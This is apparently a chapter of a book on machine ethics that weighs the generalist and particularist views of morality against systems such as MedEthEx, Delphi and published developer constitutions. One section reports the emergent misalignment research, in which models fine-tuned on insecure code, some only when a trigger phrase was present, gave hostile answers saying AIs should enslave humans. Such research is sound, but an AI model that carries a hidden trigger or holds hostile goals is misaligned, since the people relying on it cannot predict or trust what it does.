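Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, also taught a program from cases, but they wanted it to produce a principle that people could read. They think a machine that judges correctly but cannot justify its judgements lacks something essential. Their advisory program MedEthEx (2006) deals with one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

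The Andersons started with three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Each action gets a score from +2 to −2 for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. To compare two actions, the program subtracts one's scores from the other's. It then looks for a rule, based on these differences, that always selects the right action. It starts with a rule that is far too general and narrows it whenever a training case contradicts it.

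The dilemma had 18 possible cases. The Andersons gave the program the answers to four, and the rule it found gave the answers that ethicists accept for the other 14. The rule is that the worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or sacrifice a great benefit.

Suppose that a patient refuses an antibiotic for a dangerous infection. In one version, he refuses because of an irrational fear of the drug. In the other, he understands the danger and refuses because of a lifelong religious conviction. We might score the two versions like this:

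| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, if he is irrationally afraid | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Autonomy, if he acts on a settled conviction | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| Avoiding harm, in both versions | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Doing good, in both versions | −2 | +2 | +4 |

With these scores, the rule is to try again if the difference for autonomy is at least −2 and the difference is either at least 1 for harm or at least 3 for benefit. So the worker should try again with the frightened patient but accept the other patient's refusal.

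Generalists can point out that four cases were enough to find a short principle that settled the rest, and that apparently nobody had stated it before. The Andersons then used the same principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, explain that an overseer first tells EthEl how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. EthEl uses this to determine when a reminder is justified and when a refusal is serious enough to report.

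The Andersons' method could not have found evidence for holism, because in any rule it can produce, satisfying a duty never counts against an action. It could not, for example, have discovered a case in which respecting autonomy was a reason to interfere. The scoring also leaves the hardest question to people, who must decide whether the patient's fear makes his refusal less than fully autonomous. Particularists would say that this decision takes moral skill. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* notes that the principle is short enough for people to reason with but covers a very limited domain.

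The Andersons chose medicine partly because ethicists agree about many medical cases. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, recommends that people stay involved in decisions when there is no agreement about the ethics. The Andersons' approach would therefore help Berta's friend only if there were a set of agreed cases about harmful secrets, and someone could say how badly each option would violate each duty.

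An earlier program, Truth-Teller, did less but might be more useful to the friend. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify it as particularist, like Guarini's network. It compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons that apply to both, to only one, or more strongly to one. It leaves the decision to the user, who could take the list to Berta and ask whether she had considered everything on it.

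### What Delphi learned from 1.7 million verdicts

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from a far larger and more varied set of cases. Its developers began with a language model, a network trained on a large body of text, which had also been trained to answer common-sense questions. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they then trained it on 1.7 million verdicts about everyday situations. Researchers had paid educated white Americans for most of these verdicts. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an earlier account of the project, the developers took the verdicts unchanged from existing collections.

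Delphi produces a brief verdict on a short description. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which extra details complicated a simple action. Whenever a detail changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. When the researchers also counted how far the verdict moved, Delphi's agreement with people was 74.5 per cent.

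Delphi is better evidence for Dancy's suggestion than Guarini's small network. Its developers gave it no list of morally relevant features and no rules for combining them, yet its verdicts changed with context much as people's do. But this doesn't show that morality lacks principles. A network with 11 billion adjustable connections can represent either an extremely complicated principle or a way of judging that has no principle behind it, and Delphi's success doesn't show which it has learned. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* points out that a computer might be able to use even a principle that would fill a thousand encyclopaedia volumes, though no person could reason with it.

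On 1,000 examples that were not in its training data, Delphi's verdicts matched people's 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 79.5 per cent without examples to guide it. Delphi scored 86.9 per cent when trained on only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, and about 93 per cent when trained on all of them. Defeasible generalisations could explain this, because a learner would pick up the usual rules from a few cases and need many more for the exceptions. But Delphi's earlier training had already covered a great deal about language and ordinary life, so its fast learning doesn't prove that the moral pattern is simple.

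The model learned more from detailed examples than from simple ones. Its accuracy was 89.7 per cent when it was trained on a mixture of simple descriptions, such as "speaking", and detailed ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". Training on simple descriptions alone gave 87.1 per cent, even though there were seven times as many of them. Particularists can welcome this result, since they hold that we learn what a feature does by seeing it in context. Generalists who believe in weak contributory principles can accept it too, because knowing whether a feature counts for or against an act isn't enough to know when something else outweighs it.

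Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent measures agreement with the people checking its answers, so it shows accuracy only if those people are mostly right, as when a novice tests an adviser. The answers that Delphi had to match weren't all moral judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives the example of drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, which Delphi classified as bad. Delphi also classified drinking coffee as something a Mormon shouldn't do. The first answer looks like medical advice and the second like a report of a religious rule. The paper also questions how anyone could tell whether a collection of situations was representative of those that call for moral judgement. Without a way to tell, a high score on the collection is weak evidence of accuracy on other cases.

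### One hundred lives and one hundred and one

People who tried Delphi soon found answers that no sensible adviser would give. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil describes asking Delphi whether to kill one person to save others. Delphi's answer was no if this would save one person, yes for 100, and no for 101.

Holists don't have this kind of change between cases in mind, since saving one extra life doesn't explain why killing should become wrong again. Generalists will add that a simple rule, such as "saving more lives never makes a killing harder to justify", would have prevented the mistake. They are right, though the rule wouldn't determine whether killing one person to save 100 is permissible.

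Other failures came from the verdicts Delphi was trained on. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi classified spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and gave a negative verdict only when the sum reached $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist and sexist answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

Jiang and colleagues tested for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that Delphi should agree with all 8,094 sentences. It disagreed with 1.3 per cent, most often when the people were poor, homeless or from regions of conflict. When they changed "have" to "should have", it disagreed with only 0.2 per cent. The new wording isn't quite equivalent, because someone might deny that poor people have a right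 in practice while believing that they should. Even so, the remaining errors are a partial answer to Wallach's question, because they show that a training set tens of thousands of times larger than Guarini's did not remove bias. Some of the bias probably came from the training set itself.

### Adding principles to the examples

Jiang and colleagues didn't want Delphi to learn from examples alone. They took their approach from the political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in competent people's judgements about particular cases. He later argued that moral theory must "work from both ends", so that we sometimes change a principle to fit our judgements and sometimes reject a widespread judgement because it conflicts with a principle of justice. Examples capture details that a short list of rules would miss, and they reduce the influence of the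 researchers' own moral opinions. But if most people who supply the examples share a prejudice, a program trained only on those examples will reproduce it.

Delphi+ was one of two remedies the researchers tried. They collected people's corrections of Delphi's answers to real questions, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and added these corrections to the training data. Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the human-rights sentences, down from 1.3 per cent for Delphi. Although principles of justice guided the choice of questions, Delphi+ still learned only from cases.

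The other remedy, DelphiHYBRID, uses explicit rules. It handles a case in four steps:

1. Paraphrase the description and break it into parts. "Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" contains "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Collect Delphi's verdict on each paraphrase and part, together with the verdicts of rules such as "do not kill".
3. Mark the pairs of verdicts that logically conflict.
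4. Choose the overall verdict that fits best with all of these, rejecting those that cause the most conflict.

Delphi alone classified mass genocide for the greater good as neutral. The combined system classified it as negative, because the verdict on genocide and the rule against killing outweighed the approval of a greater good. The combined system was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi alone on extreme cases of this kind that users had devised to mislead Delphi, but 2.0 per cent less accurate on ordinary cases.

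This experiment gives some support to both sides. The rules corrected judgements that had gone badly wrong, as generalists would expect, and made it possible to trace where a verdict came from. But they also spoiled some verdicts that examples alone had got right, which fits McNaughton's warning that principles can be a hindrance. None of the rules was decisive by itself. "Do not kill" contributed to the result but could be outweighed by other considerations, so the system's success supports contributory principles rather than exceptionless ones. Which method the friend should prefer depends on whether an occasional outrageous answer is worse than a slight loss of accuracy on ordinary problems.

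### Rules and judgement in developers' documents

Developers of the general-purpose language models that many people now ask for advice publish documents about how the models should behave. Anthropic's is the most explicit about the choice between rules and judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder for users to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgement can adapt to new situations, but it is harder to predict and evaluate.

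Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, and compare this with trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. They also want the model to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule they might have written. This resembles Väyrynen's view that someone who understands what is wrong with lying can recognise exceptions that no list contains. But Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, a shorter statement that accompanied the document, describes good judgement as applying broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules, so the approach isn't Dancy's particularism.

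The constitution keeps a few "hard constraints", which the model should obey even if someone has persuaded it that ethics requires otherwise. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when mistakes would be very severe, when judgement may not be robust, or when people would have an incentive to exploit flexibility. A particularist could accept this, since the constraints are guides and need not be standards. They serve the same purpose as the publicly stated principles that McKeever and Ridge recommend as a guard against special pleading.

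OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, also combines rules with cases. Users and business customers can change some of its rules, which are defaults, but cannot change others. It illustrates many of the rules with sample conversations.

These documents show what developers want, not how well models follow it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its training doesn't always succeed. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, provides more direct evidence about the value of stating principles. Earlier models had to infer safety policies from labelled examples. Guan and colleagues taught models the text of the policies and trained them to reason about it before answering. The models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into giving harmful help, and refused fewer harmless requests. This supports generalists on the question of teaching, but the models also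 spent longer reasoning than earlier models, so the written policies may not explain all of the improvement.

### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Dancy says an earlier case teaches us only what might well matter in the next one. Askell and colleagues believe a language model can generalise a lesson much more widely. They worry that if they trained a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people.

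Betley and colleagues (2025) found an example of such spreading in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of answering requests for computer code with insecure code, without warning the user. The examples contained nothing else about ethics. But about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were harmful or hostile, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

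In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no hostile answers. The lesson the model learned from the code therefore depended on the circumstances in which it had supplied the code.

Holists can use the control experiment as an illustration, because writing insecure code is a betrayal in one setting and a help in the other, and the training had different effects in each. Generalists can use the main result, because the model went far beyond the cases in its training, as if it had learned something general from them. The experiment doesn't settle what makes actions right, since it concerns the effects of training. It bears more directly on McDowell's claim that a person can't fully have one virtue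 without the others. In this model, at least, a fault in one area spread to others, although most of its answers to the selected questions remained harmless.

The finding gives people who rely on a model's record a reason to be wary of updates. A developer can retrain a model on a few thousand examples and change how it answers questions that seem unrelated to them. We don't expect a similar change in a person, such as someone who gives a friend bad advice about software and soon afterwards becomes hostile to everyone. After retraining, the model's earlier successes are evidence about a somewhat different system.

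Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. These models gave hostile answers to other questions when the phrase was present, but hardly ever without it. Someone who didn't know the phrase could collect thousands of good answers and still have no idea what the model would do when it appeared. Berta's record could in principle hide a similar weakness, but nobody could plant one so deliberately.

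### Whether a model's good answers support its next one

We can give a model a much longer moral test than we could give Berta. If Delphi matches people's verdicts in 928 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the margin of error is only about 1.6 percentage points, because 1.96 × √(0.928 × 0.072/1,000) ≈ 0.016. Berta's twenty correct verdicts ruled out only error rates of 15 per cent or more. So if the next question comes from the same source as the test and the verdicts used for marking are right, we have better evidence about Delphi than about Berta. But users choose their own questions, such as the one about saving 101 lives, rather than drawing them at random from Delphi's training set.

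Many people are nevertheless impressed by models' moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in *The New York Times*. The researchers asked 900 Americans to rate Appiah's and GPT-4o's advice on the same dilemmas. On average, people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In another part of the research, people preferred an earlier model's explanations of moral judgements to those of a representative sample of Americans.

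The ratings show that novices find the advice persuasive, but not whether the model or Appiah was right when the two disagreed. A model that has learned what people like to read also has an advantage unrelated to ethics. Particularists could point out that readers valued advice tailored to a particular problem, and generalists could point out that readers valued reasons they could follow. The study didn't separate the two, so it supports neither side. Berta's friend should treat a high rating only as a reason to consider the model's arguments.

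One way to test moral advice without knowing the right answer is to ask the same question in different words. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They worded each dilemma so that "yes" meant acting in one version and not acting in the other, much as the friend could ask either "Should I break this confidence?" or "Should I keep it?" Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both, so their advice depended on the wording. The 474 human participants did not show this tendency. The researchers got the same result with everyday dilemmas from Reddit and another 491 people. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting.

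Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and found that the biases probably came from that training. Developers may therefore be able to remove them, and newer models may do better or worse than those in the study. But whether or not particularism is right, a model that gives opposite advice about the same case must be wrong in one of its answers, because changing "break" to "keep" in the question changes nothing about the secret or the people it affects.

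The friend would have to wait months before asking Berta the same question again, but a model that starts each conversation without access to earlier ones cannot be influenced by its previous answers. The friend could put the same secret to it in twenty different wordings in one afternoon. If the advice changes with the wording, the friend should give it little weight. If the advice stays the same, the friend could then change a detail that ought to matter, such as whether the third person already knows, because a model that ignored every detail would also have given the same advice twenty times.
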